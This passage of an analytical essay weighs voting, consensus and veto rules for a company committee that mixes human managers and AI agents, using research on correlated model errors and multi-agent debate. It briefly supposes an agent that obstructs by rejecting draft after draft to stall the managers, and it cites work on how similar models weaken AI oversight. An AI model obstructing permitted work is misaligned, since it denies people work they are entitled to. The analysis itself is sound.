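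*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reached the same figure by a different method. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of these "mistakes" are debatable. But on another test, where the models chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed, the nine were worth only 2.0 voters.

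The table shows how a correlation of this size would affect the contract committee. Each of the five members is right 70 per cent of the time, and the managers judge independently. The middle row uses Li and Hai's model with a correlation of 0.60 between the agents' scores.

| The agents' mistakes | Each agent has a vote | Only one agent has a vote | The agents' majority counts as one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
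| Independent | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.819 |
| Correlated as between different models | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.794 |
| Always the same | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.784 |

Even with three different models, then, three agent votes would give the committee no more accuracy than one. More agents would not help much either. In Li and Hai's model, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ρ the correlation between scores, the accuracy of an unlimited number of agents voting by majority is

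Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

With *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 0.75, which is less than two managers and one agent achieve together.

Correlation also gives a manager less reason to trust a unanimous view. If the three agents were independent, they would be right 93 per cent of the time when they all agreed, but with the correlation in the middle row they would be right only 80 per cent of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

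Sasahara and colleagues also suggest treating a low rate of disagreement among the agents as a warning sign, which a company can check without knowing which decisions were right. Three independent agents, each with an accuracy of 0.7, would disagree on 63 per cent of contracts, while the correlated agents in the middle row would disagree on 38 per cent. Agents also disagree less on easy contracts, so a low rate is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove correlation.

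### Do stronger models err together more?

Existing evidence suggests that AI models do make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. This correction is needed because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time are both right or both wrong in 82 per cent of cases. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

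These studies used models from 2024 and earlier, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, replacing the committee's agents with better ones would make each vote more reliable but the three votes less independent, which would reduce the benefit of having three votes instead of one.

Accurate agents can still be worth using when they make the same mistakes. Three identical agents that are right 85 per cent of the time give the committee an accuracy of 85 per cent, slightly more than five independent members who are each right 70 per cent of the time. When Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which firms used language models to rank applicants, firms did best with the latest models, even though these were more correlated than a random selection. Difference alone is therefore not a good reason for a company to choose weak agents.

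### Different models

Using several models is better than running one model several times, since Li and Hai found correlations of about 0.6 between families and close to 1 within a model. But the votes of different models are still not independent. Kohli's most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of voters fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models erred on the same hard items.

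Knowing which companies built two models is therefore a weak guide to how much their mistakes overlap. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using a procedure in which two agents propose findings about a claim and a third audits them. When they replaced the auditor with a model from another family, the verdicts were no more accurate and no more independent of a separate judge that had read the same evidence.

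A mixed panel can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *SLMJury* (2026) formed panels of three from the five best small models, and the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. A company can follow the best model only if it knows which one that is, and this requires the track records discussed in the previous section.

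### Different information

Small variations in what the agents receive make little difference. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the answer options and raised the randomness of the replies, but the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Pavlíček and colleagues had more success asking one small model five times and shuffling the evidence each time. The majority was right on 196 of 300 claims, compared with 186 for a single reading.

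Larger differences in the input seem more promising. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) built three classifiers on one model to identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings, and gave each a different representation of the input. Their majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any single classifier, because they tended to make different mistakes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked each agent in a failed system to work out what had gone wrong, based on its own part in the system, and then to vote privately. In all nine combinations of model and test, the agents identified the source of the failure better than a single outside model did. When they read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to converge on the same culprit, often the wrong one.

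These results are consistent with *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026), which argues that adding agents creates only "pseudo-diversity" unless they draw on independent models, tools or evidence. On the contract committee, one agent could study the supplier's accounts, another its delivery record and a third the draft contract. Each would know less and might judge the whole contract less accurately. But if splitting the documents made the agents' mistakes fully independent and lowered their accuracy from 0.70 to 0.65, the committee would still be right 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent in the middle row of the table. No study has shown that splitting documents produces full independence, so the real gain would be smaller.

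### Weights that discount correlation

The weights in the previous section depend only on each member's accuracy, so they count the same mistake three times if three agents make it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that this flaw remains however many judges a panel has. Better weights would also account for how much the members' mistakes overlap. If three agents always vote alike, each should get a third of the weight that one of them would get alone, so that their model gets one vote in total.

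In practice, reweighting votes has improved accuracy only modestly. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges whose mistakes overlapped with those of the other judges or of the model they were judging, which improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote. Discounting for overlap with the judged model would matter on the committee if an agent proposed a contract and other agents built on the same model voted on it. Kohli had less success. He estimated how accurate the panel would have been with independent judges, and the best of the stable weighting methods closed only 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that estimate. A method that used the measured correlations directly closed 21 per cent of the gap on one test but did worse than a majority vote on another.

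Li and Hai gave every model an equal vote and set the number of approvals required according to whether wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting an item was worse. On items they had not used to choose the thresholds, a plain majority had an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the threshold only by how serious each kind of mistake was, as if the models erred independently, reduced the loss to 52.5. Also allowing for the correlations between the models' errors reduced it to 50.8. Most of the improvement came from the first step, so a company with limited time should start by working out how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

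Discounting also can't correct an error that every member makes, however good the estimates are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes cases in which a vulnerable subgroup of judges fails from those in which all of them fail together. A weighted vote can favour the other judges when only some fail, but if every member has voted for the same bad contract, no set of positive weights will reject it.

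### Don't people make the same mistakes too?

The managers' votes are probably not independent either, because people also share errors. Kohli estimated that ten human answers per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.17 between people's errors. The correlation for the nine models on the same three sets of items was more than twice as high, between 0.33 and 0.39.

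The comparison may make managers' votes look more independent than they are. Kohli's figure is for people drawn at random from a large pool, whereas two managers in one company may have had the same training, heard the same sales pitch and want to please the same director. If they always voted alike, giving the model a single vote would be a mistake, because the managers would always outvote it and the committee's accuracy would be 0.7. Giving three independent agents a vote each would raise this to 0.784. The managers' mistakes may also overlap with the agents' if they read the agents' recommendations before voting. The figures in the table would then be too high, except for the 0.700, where the agents decide every case. The company should therefore compare its managers' past votes before deciding how many votes to give the agents.

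## When should everyone have to agree?

Most companies consider approving a bad contract worse than rejecting a good one, since a bad supplier can stop production while a missed contract may cost only a small discount. A majority vote gives the two mistakes equal weight. Requiring more votes for approval makes bad approvals rarer and mistaken rejections more common, and both effects are largest when approval must be unanimous.

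### How many votes for which mistake

Suppose each of the contract committee's five members approves a good contract with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. In the first two columns of figures, all five judge independently. In the last two, the managers still judge independently, but the three agents' errors are about as strongly correlated as Li and Hai found between different models.

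| Votes required | Good contracts that pass | Bad contracts that pass | Good, with correlated agents | Bad, with correlated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.837 | 0.163 | 0.779 | 0.221 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.031 | 0.563 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.002 | 0.244 | 0.011 |

With independent members, unanimity stops nearly all the bad contracts but also five out of six good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on *L*, the cost of approving a bad contract divided by the cost of missing a good one. Suppose that half of the proposed contracts are good. Going from three votes to four loses 0.309 of the good contracts and stops 0.132 of the bad ones, so it is worthwhile if *L* is above 0.309/0.132, or about 2.3. The same calculation for the other voting rules shows that two votes are enough if *L* is below 0.43, a majority is best between 0.43 and 2.3, four votes are best from 2.3 to 12.7, and unanimity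 is best from 12.7 to about 69. Above that, the company would do better to reject all contracts without reviewing them.

These limits are also the odds that a contract is good, given the votes. For example, a contract with three approvals and two rejections has odds of 2.3 to 1. The committee should approve a contract only if its odds exceed *L*.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* how the best threshold depends on the proposals and the members. If good and bad contracts are not equally common, *L* must be multiplied by the ratio of bad contracts to good ones. When nine in ten are good, a majority is best until a bad approval costs 21 times as much as a missed contract, and unanimity is best only when it costs more than 114 times as much. A stricter rule is better when members are lenient. If good and bad contracts were equally common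 and each member approved 90 per cent of the good ones and 50 per cent of the bad ones, members would still be right 70 per cent of the time, but requiring four votes would be better than requiring three even if both mistakes cost the same.

The threshold should also rise when the committee grows, though by less than the number of new members. Sah and Stiglitz find that if members make both mistakes equally often, the threshold should rise by about one vote for every two members added. This matters with AI agents because adding one costs little. If the company added two more agents and still required three approvals, the share of bad contracts that pass would rise from 16 to 35 per cent. If it required all seven members to agree, only 8 per cent of the good contracts would pass.

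A strict rule offers less protection when the agents are correlated. In the table, correlation more than quadruples the share of bad contracts that pass unanimously. With correlation, each approval is weaker evidence that the contract is good, so the company needs more approvals at a given *L*. A majority is best only when *L* is below about 1.5, four votes up to about 5, and unanimity beyond that. Li and Hai chose thresholds for real models with and without allowing for correlation, and the two methods gave different results in 41 per cent of cases.

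Unanimity can even be a bad sign if members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad contracts than on good ones. Suppose that three agents judge good contracts independently, but either all approve or all reject a well-disguised bad one. If only two approve, the contract must be good, because the agents never split on a bad one. If all three approve, the odds that it is good are only 1.14 to 1.

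### One check after another

A company can require two approvals without holding a meeting. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of arranging fallible decision-makers. In a hierarchy, the second screener sees a proposal only if the first approves it, and both must approve it for it to pass. In a polyarchy, approval from either is enough. If two independent screeners each approve 70 per cent of good contracts and 30 per cent of bad ones, a hierarchy passes 49 per cent of the good contracts and 9 per cent of the bad ones, while a polyarchy passes 91 per cent of the good and 51 per cent of the bad. If half of the proposed contracts are good, the hierarchy is better whenever approving a bad contract costs more than missing a good one.

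*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that theorists usually use "hierarchy" and "unanimity" for the same rule, because both require every screener's approval. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two can differ in cost. In a committee, everyone evaluates every proposal, while in a hierarchy the second screener sees only what the first has approved. If an agent screens 100 contracts, half of them good, a manager has to read only the 50 it approves. If the manager went first, the same contracts would pass, but she would have to read all 100, so the cheaper screener should usually go first.

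A company has a hierarchy of this kind when an agent's proposals need a manager's consent, as long as the agent proposes only contracts that it judges to be good and the manager still judges for herself. If either the agent or the manager can renew a contract alone, the company has a polyarchy, and half of the bad renewals would go through. That may be acceptable for cheap supplies that the company can cancel at any time.

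Requiring consent protects the company less if the agent searches so widely that most of what it finds is poor. Suppose it screens 1,000 suppliers, of whom only 100 are good. It passes 70 good and 270 bad ones to the manager, who approves 49 of the good and 81 of the bad. Most of the contracts she signs are bad, although she is as careful as before. One advantage of using software as a screener is that the company could set it to propose less often. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies Sah and Stiglitz's analysis to people and machines working together. It points out that developers can specify how a machine-learning model trades off accepting bad options against rejecting good ones, while people are hard to train to a particular balance and may be inconsistent.

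### What agreement costs

Sah and Stiglitz assume that the members share a goal and differ only in their judgement. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied groups whose decisions can benefit some members and harm others. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they asked which rule a person would choose before knowing which side she would be on in later decisions.

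A person choosing a decision rule faces two costs. One is the harm she expects from decisions that others make against her interests, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity because she can veto anything that would harm her. The other is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which grows as more people have to agree. The best rule for her is the one with the lowest total cost. This argument does not favour a bare majority, and Buchanan and Tullock see little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49.

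The time and effort needed to reach agreement rise especially steeply near unanimity. If three votes out of five are enough, a member who demands a favour in return for her vote gains little, because the others can turn to someone else. If all five must agree, she can hold out for most of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, that such bargaining is a waste for the group as a whole because it only moves gains from one member to another. If the effort of reaching agreement were all that mattered, the best rule would be to let one person decide.

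Different decisions therefore call for different rules. Buchanan and Tullock reserve near-unanimity for decisions that could do someone severe harm, such as changing what an owner may do with her land. In some American towns, objections from 20 per cent of the nearby owners could block an exception to the zoning plan. A company might require a department's consent before outsourcing that department's work, but not before changing the brand of printer paper. It can also reduce the need for consent by charging each contract to the department that asks for it, so other departments don't pay for a decision they opposed.

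On this reasoning, an AI agent has no claim to a veto for its own protection, because it bears none of the external costs. If it speaks for a department, the veto belongs to that department. The theory also assumes that nobody can predict a permanent coalition, but three agents built on one model come close to being one, and they already hold a majority. They would have to win over one manager under a four-vote rule and both under unanimity. A manager choosing the rule in advance would therefore have reason to ask for at least four votes.

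### Fast agents and slow managers

AI agents can speed up agreement by reading a contract, drafting alternatives and checking a revised clause in minutes, but they don't shorten the wait for a person whose consent is necessary. Suppose the three agents vote within five minutes, one manager takes a day and the other takes three days. The committee can then approve a contract in five minutes by majority vote, in a day if four votes are required and in three days if the vote must be unanimous. Making the agents ten times faster would barely change the last two figures.

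Revisions increase the difference. If a manager objects to a clause and both managers must consent to the new version, the contract may wait another three days, even if an agent rewrites the clause in seconds. The committee saves time only if the agents find and settle likely objections before either manager sees the draft.

Agents that are cheap to run might even make bargaining worse. Buchanan and Tullock expect unanimity to reward the most stubborn bargainer. An agent told to cut costs could reject draft after draft at almost no expense, while each rejection would take up more of the managers' time. If agents have vetoes, the company should limit how often they can veto the same contract.

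Speed also affects how carefully a committee considers a case. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee whose members can vote or continue to gather information. Rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. Agents ready to vote after five minutes could have the same effect, because three of them can end the discussion before either manager has opened the contract. The company can prevent this by setting a minimum time before the count, without changing the threshold.

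### When members vote against their own judgement

So far, we have assumed that every member votes for what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that members who think strategically may vote against their beliefs, and that unanimity can then lead juries to convict more innocent people.

A vote matters only if it changes the result. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the result only if everyone else votes to convict. If the others vote honestly, then in that situation they have all seen evidence of guilt, which may outweigh her own impression that the defendant is innocent. She may therefore vote to convict, although she would acquit if she were deciding alone.

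Approving a contract in the committee corresponds to convicting a defendant. Suppose that approval must be unanimous, approving a bad contract is as harmful as rejecting a good one, and half of the contracts are good. A member who has found a contract bad knows that her vote matters only if the other four approve. If they vote according to their findings, their four approvals and her own finding would make the odds 12.7 to 1 that the contract is good, so she should approve too. But if everyone always approved, she would learn nothing from the other votes and should follow her own finding. In the stable outcome, members approve every contract they find good and about 58 per cent of those they find bad.

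The committee then approves 51 per cent of the good contracts and 18 per cent of the bad ones. With honest majority voting, it would approve 84 per cent of the good contracts and 16 per cent of the bad ones. If the committee had twelve strategic members instead of five, it would approve 21 per cent of the bad contracts under unanimity. This illustrates Feddersen and Pesendorfer's finding that a jury can become more likely to convict an innocent defendant as it grows.

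In the example, this problem disappears if *L* is above 12.7, because even four other approvals would not then persuade a member to approve a contract she has found bad. Unanimity also becomes the best threshold at that point, so members who accept the company's estimate of the costs have no reason to vote strategically under a threshold chosen to fit it. They may vote strategically if they disagree with the estimate, for example if the company requires unanimity because it thinks a bad supplier would be ruinous, while the members think it would be a nuisance.

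### Does discussion solve the problem?

Real juries talk before they vote, and in many courts a split jury leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. Peter Coughlan added these features to the model in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). He identified conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote against their own judgement, and showed that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

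The possibility of a mistrial changes the juror's reasoning because her vote now also matters when all the others want to acquit. The contract committee could copy this by requiring unanimity for rejection as well as for approval, and reconsidering any contract on which it splits. If the five members voted honestly and independently, 98.6 per cent of their decisions on the first ballot would be correct, but that ballot would decide only 17 per cent of the contracts.

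If members discuss what they found before voting, share a goal and report honestly, they all end up with the same information. If wrongly approving a contract is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, all five would want to approve any contract that at least three of them had found good. They would vote together, so majority and unanimity rules would give the same result.

Laboratory experiments partly support both sides. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey gave groups of three or six people a jury-like task, with or without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the theory predicted the groups' decisions less well than individual votes, and wrongful convictions were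 less common under unanimity than under majority rule.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. The three rules produced clearly different results when members could not discuss the decision, as theory predicted. Discussion made the differences considerably smaller, and groups used their information better under every rule.

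A company's choice of threshold may still matter, because a busy group may stop discussing as soon as it has enough votes, which brings back the differences between the rules. According to Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen doubted that unanimity gets people talking as much as its supporters believed. The experiments involved only people, so separate tests are needed to find out whether AI agents gain as much from discussion.

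### Who should have a veto?

A company can give every member a veto, give one only to the managers, or let members delay a contract but not block it permanently. With the right to delay, any member who opposes an approved contract can force a second vote, which is decided by a majority. The table compares these options for five independent members who vote honestly and are equally accurate.

| Arrangement | Good contracts that pass | Bad contracts that pass | What an agent that always objects can do |
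|---|---|---|---|
| Every member has a veto | 0.168 | 0.002 | Block every contract |
| Majority vote, each manager has a veto | 0.477 | 0.059 | Cast one vote against |
| Majority vote, any member can force a second vote | 0.728 to 0.837 | 0.029 to 0.163 | Delay every approved contract |

If every member has a veto, one faulty agent can stop all purchasing. Giving vetoes only to the managers avoids this, but if all members are independent, requiring four votes passes more of the good contracts and fewer of the bad ones. The managers' vetoes become more useful when the agents' errors are correlated. With the degree of correlation used earlier, 4.5 per cent of the bad contracts pass with the managers' vetoes, compared with 7.6 per cent under the four-vote rule, but the vetoes also reduce the share of good contracts that pass from 56 to 43 per cent. On accuracy alone, they are the best of the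 strict rules only for *L* between about 4.4 and 5.4. The case for them is stronger if the managers are more accurate than the agents, or if they answer for the departments that would bear the harm.

The value of a right to delay depends on what happens during the delay. If members vote again on the same evidence, they will probably vote the same way and make as many mistakes as before. If the second vote were independent of the first, the committee would pass 73 per cent of the good contracts and 3 per cent of the bad ones, better on both counts than requiring four votes. New evidence, such as a fresh credit report or a call to one of the supplier's customers, would bring the committee closer to that result. Delay also weakens hold-ups, because an objector can make the others wait but can't refuse forever. However, if everyone who opposed an approved contract used the right, 83 per cent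 of approvals would go to a second vote. The company could require each objector to name a fact that someone can check before the deadline.

The case for giving an agent a veto is stronger when the veto covers one narrow question. Sah and Stiglitz find that if screeners almost never reject good projects, extra scrutiny can only help, leaving aside its cost. An agent that compares suppliers with a sanctions list might come close to meeting that condition. If it wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the good contracts that a majority had approved and caught 20 per cent of the bad ones, its veto would be worthwhile whenever a bad approval cost more than about a quarter as much as a missed contract. A manager should still be able to lift the veto after checking the supplier's identity, because two companies can have the same name.

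## Do AI agents decide better by voting or by consensus?

When Goeree and Yariv let groups of people talk before deciding, the groups used their information better and the choice of decision rule mattered less. The evidence that discussion helps groups of AI agents is weaker. Much of a group's advantage over a single agent seems to come from tallying answers the agents reached separately, and discussion can reduce that advantage. But discussion is essential when each agent knows something the others don't.

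### Seven rules, the same questions

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave groups of three agents the same questions under seven decision rules. All the agents in a group ran on the same version of Meta's Llama 3 (2024), with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model wrote an expert role for each agent to suit the question.

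Under the four voting rules, the agents discussed the question for three rounds, each wrote a final answer, and then all voted. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided up to 25 points among them or approved as many as it liked. Under the three consensus rules, one agent proposed an answer, and each agent after it either agreed with the previous message or offered an alternative. The discussion ended when enough agents in a row had agreed.

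In a group of three, the two consensus thresholds below unanimity both require two agents to agree, so any difference between their scores is probably due to chance. With the small model, the scores differed by up to 3.5 percentage points.

Also with the small model, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on three knowledge tests, and voting beat consensus by 13.2 points on three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. The table gives the underlying averages. Its last row comes from Kaesberg's 2024 thesis, which reports the same experiments at greater length.

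| Test | One agent (8B) | Voting (8B) | Consensus (8B) | One agent (70B) | Voting (70B) | Consensus (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| StrategyQA (several steps) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
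| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| Advanced mathematics | 8.7 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

The single agent reasons step by step before it answers. The voting averages leave out approval voting, which often produced no winner. SQuAD scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

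Almost all of voting's lead on reasoning comes from two tests. On one of them, MuSR, voting leads by 26 points with the small model. Kaesberg warns that the small model had trouble following the instructions on this test, both alone and under consensus. The large model had no such trouble, and its groups did slightly better under consensus. The gap is therefore due more to a weak model's difficulty in following a prompt than to the decision rules.

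The other is SQuAD 2.0, where voting wins by about 13 points with either model. Agents answer questions about a passage, but some passages don't contain the answer. Voting did better on the questions with an answer, while consensus did better on those without one, and the stricter levels of consensus did best. Kaesberg's explanation is that the unanswerable questions are often written to mislead, so one agent falls for a plausible answer and the others then vote for it. Under consensus, several agents in a row have to accept it. The same pattern would appear if consensus groups were just more inclined to reply that the passage gives no answer. They would then accept fewer false answers but miss more real ones, a trade-off that any strict threshold involves. A company that asks its agents whether a contract limits the supplier's liability might accept this trade-off, because relying on a clause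 that doesn't exist could cost more than overlooking one that does.

The results with the large model give little support to the general recommendation. On mathematics, surely a reasoning task, consensus scored almost twice as high as voting. Voting led by an average of only 0.5 points over the four reasoning tests, and consensus led by 0.7 over the three knowledge tests. On five of the seven tests, a single agent using the large model and reasoning step by step did better than the average of either kind of group.

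Kaesberg's thesis also gives results for the judge, a form of leader-led rule. With the large model, the judge scored highest on StrategyQA (82.9) but did worse than voting on SQuAD and worse than consensus on mathematics.

### Was consensus faster?

Groups needed an average of 1.42 rounds to reach consensus and 3.38 rounds to decide by vote. Most of this difference comes from the set-up, because agents could not vote before the end of the third round, while a consensus could end the discussion in the first. When each agent had a single vote, groups settled 99 per cent of the MMLU questions on the first ballot. Approval voting also raised the average, because agents approved so many answers that 59 per cent of approval votes were still undecided when time ran out. Without approval voting, the average on MMLU was 3.06 rounds, close to the minimum of three.

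The extra rounds took computing time. By Kaesberg's rough measurements, which include time spent waiting in a queue, consensus took about five times as long as one agent reasoning step by step, and voting took about fifteen times as long. But the agents may not have needed three rounds. Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten on StrategyQA, and accuracy tended to fall slightly as the discussion got longer. At least on this test, an early vote could therefore have saved most of the time without lowering accuracy.

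Consensus was also quick because the agents agreed readily. Even when all three had to agree, they did so in the first round on 60 per cent of the MMLU questions. By then the second and third agents had read the first agent's answer, and Kaesberg and colleagues observed that later agents often refined that answer instead of proposing their own. On the contract committee, this would give the agent that speaks first much of the authority, although every member formally has a veto.

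The most effective remedy was to limit what agents read. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent wrote its own answer before the discussion began, and by 7.4 points when the agents exchanged no messages and saw only one another's answers from the previous round. Telling the agents to be critical made little difference, and letting them share their reasoning but not their answers lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

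Kaesberg tried changing the ballot by naming the author of each answer, adding confidence scores and giving voters the whole discussion to read, but none of these changes had a clear effect.

### What does discussion add to a vote?

If agents answer a question separately, discuss it and then vote, the group may outperform a single agent because of the discussion or because of the vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the two effects. Across seven language benchmarks, majority voting alone accounted for most of the gains that researchers usually credit to debate.

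The paper explains this result with a mathematical model in which each agent's belief, meaning the probability it gives to an answer, changes at random during the discussion. In this model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, which means that discussion may raise or lower it in a particular case but does not change it on average.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that three agents each give the right answer with probability 0.7. They all state an answer, and each agent then moves its belief halfway towards the share of right answers among the three. If *b* is the old belief and *s* is that share, the new belief is

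b′ = 0.5 × b + 0.5 × s

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.683 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.517 |
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.350 |

If we weight each new belief by its probability, the average is 0.7 again. This holds for any starting belief *b*, because the expected share of right answers is *b*. Moving a different fraction of the way towards *s* would not change the result either.

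Discussion leaves the agents' average belief unchanged but makes the agents more alike, which makes a later vote less accurate. A majority vote on the first answers would be right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for a new vote after one round of discussion. If the agents continued until nobody changed their answer, they would all agree, but they would be right 70 per cent of the time, no more often than one agent alone.

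The argument assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. This is plausible when agents mainly follow what the others say, but less so when they can check a calculation or look up a clause. If right answers are more persuasive, the average belief in the right answer rises with discussion. *Debate or Vote* reports that changes designed to bias agents towards corrections made debate more effective. The example also assumes that nobody brings new facts into the discussion.

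### Agreeing too early

A much larger set of discussions gave more favourable but less clear-cut results. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks, mostly with groups of three, five or seven agents. In most of the tests, the agents first answered separately and then read one another's answers for up to five rounds. The agents ran on freely downloadable models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. On the six question sets that did not involve programming, the first majority and the final answer compared as follows:

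| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| First majority wrong | 20.7% | 40.6% |

The share of right answers rose from 39 to 56 per cent, which suggests that discussion adds something. Some of the groups had search tools or a supervisor, so their discussions could bring in new facts or guidance. But the share also rose from 54 to 66 per cent on MMLU, where the groups had no search tools. Part of that gain may come from agents that answered "unknown" at first and gave an answer a round later. A vote among the agents that answered at first might already have been right. On ethical questions the share fell from 71 to 62 per cent.

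Even so, a wrong majority stayed wrong about twice as often as it corrected itself. A correct minority was less likely to prevail in a larger group. It prevailed in 7.9 per cent of all runs and lost in 11.4 per cent with three agents, compared with 2.5 per cent and 17.7 per cent with seven.

Pitre and colleagues then used language models to label what went wrong in 3,211 failed runs that had lasted more than one round. They found premature consensus in 1,913 of them (59.6 per cent), meaning that agents converged too early or followed the majority without checking the answer independently. An even more common fault, at 62.1 per cent, was that the group kept its original misreading of the problem despite being corrected.

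To see whether these faults distinguish bad discussions from good ones, the researchers also labelled 500 successful runs. They found premature consensus in 20 per cent of the successes and, after adjusting for the mix of questions, in 71 per cent of the failures. Plain reasoning errors were equally common in both. However, the failures were labelled with the knowledge that the group had failed, while the model that labelled the successes was not told the outcome. An agreement is easier to call premature when the answer is known to be wrong.

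A further test in the same study suggests that this mattered. The researchers took 304 debates, paired so that each question had one debate with a right result and one with a wrong result, and hid the results from the labelling model. The model labelled 134 of the debates as showing premature consensus, almost as often when the result was right as when it was wrong. Premature consensus is clearly common, but how many failures it causes remains uncertain.

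Quick agreement can be a good sign. Debates that ended after the first round had the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for longer ones. Easy questions explain part of this difference. But in the first round the agents had not yet read one another's answers, so their agreement was better evidence than agreement reached later. A company should record each agent's first answer and give more weight to agreement before the discussion than after it. Even first-round agreement is weaker evidence if the agents share a model.

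The agents' confidence is a poor signal for when to stop a debate. It rose by an average of 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and 5.5 points in those that ended with the right one. Final confidence averaged 89 and 93 out of 100, respectively, so a rule that ended the discussion at high confidence would accept many wrong answers.

Reading a group's discussion can also make an outside reviewer less likely to object to its answer. When Kaesberg showed a single agent only the group's answers to StrategyQA questions, it objected about 70 per cent of the time. When the agent could also read the discussion, it objected about 60 percentage points less often. This may have done no harm, because the reviewers' replacement answers were worse more often than they were better. But if the contract committee wants an independent second opinion, the reviewing agent should form its view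 before it reads the others' arguments.

### When each agent holds part of the facts

In the experiments so far, the agents usually had the same question and material. On a real committee, one agent may have read a supplier's accounts and another its delivery record. The other agents can't take account of a fact when they vote if the agent that knows it never mentions it, so such a committee depends on discussion.

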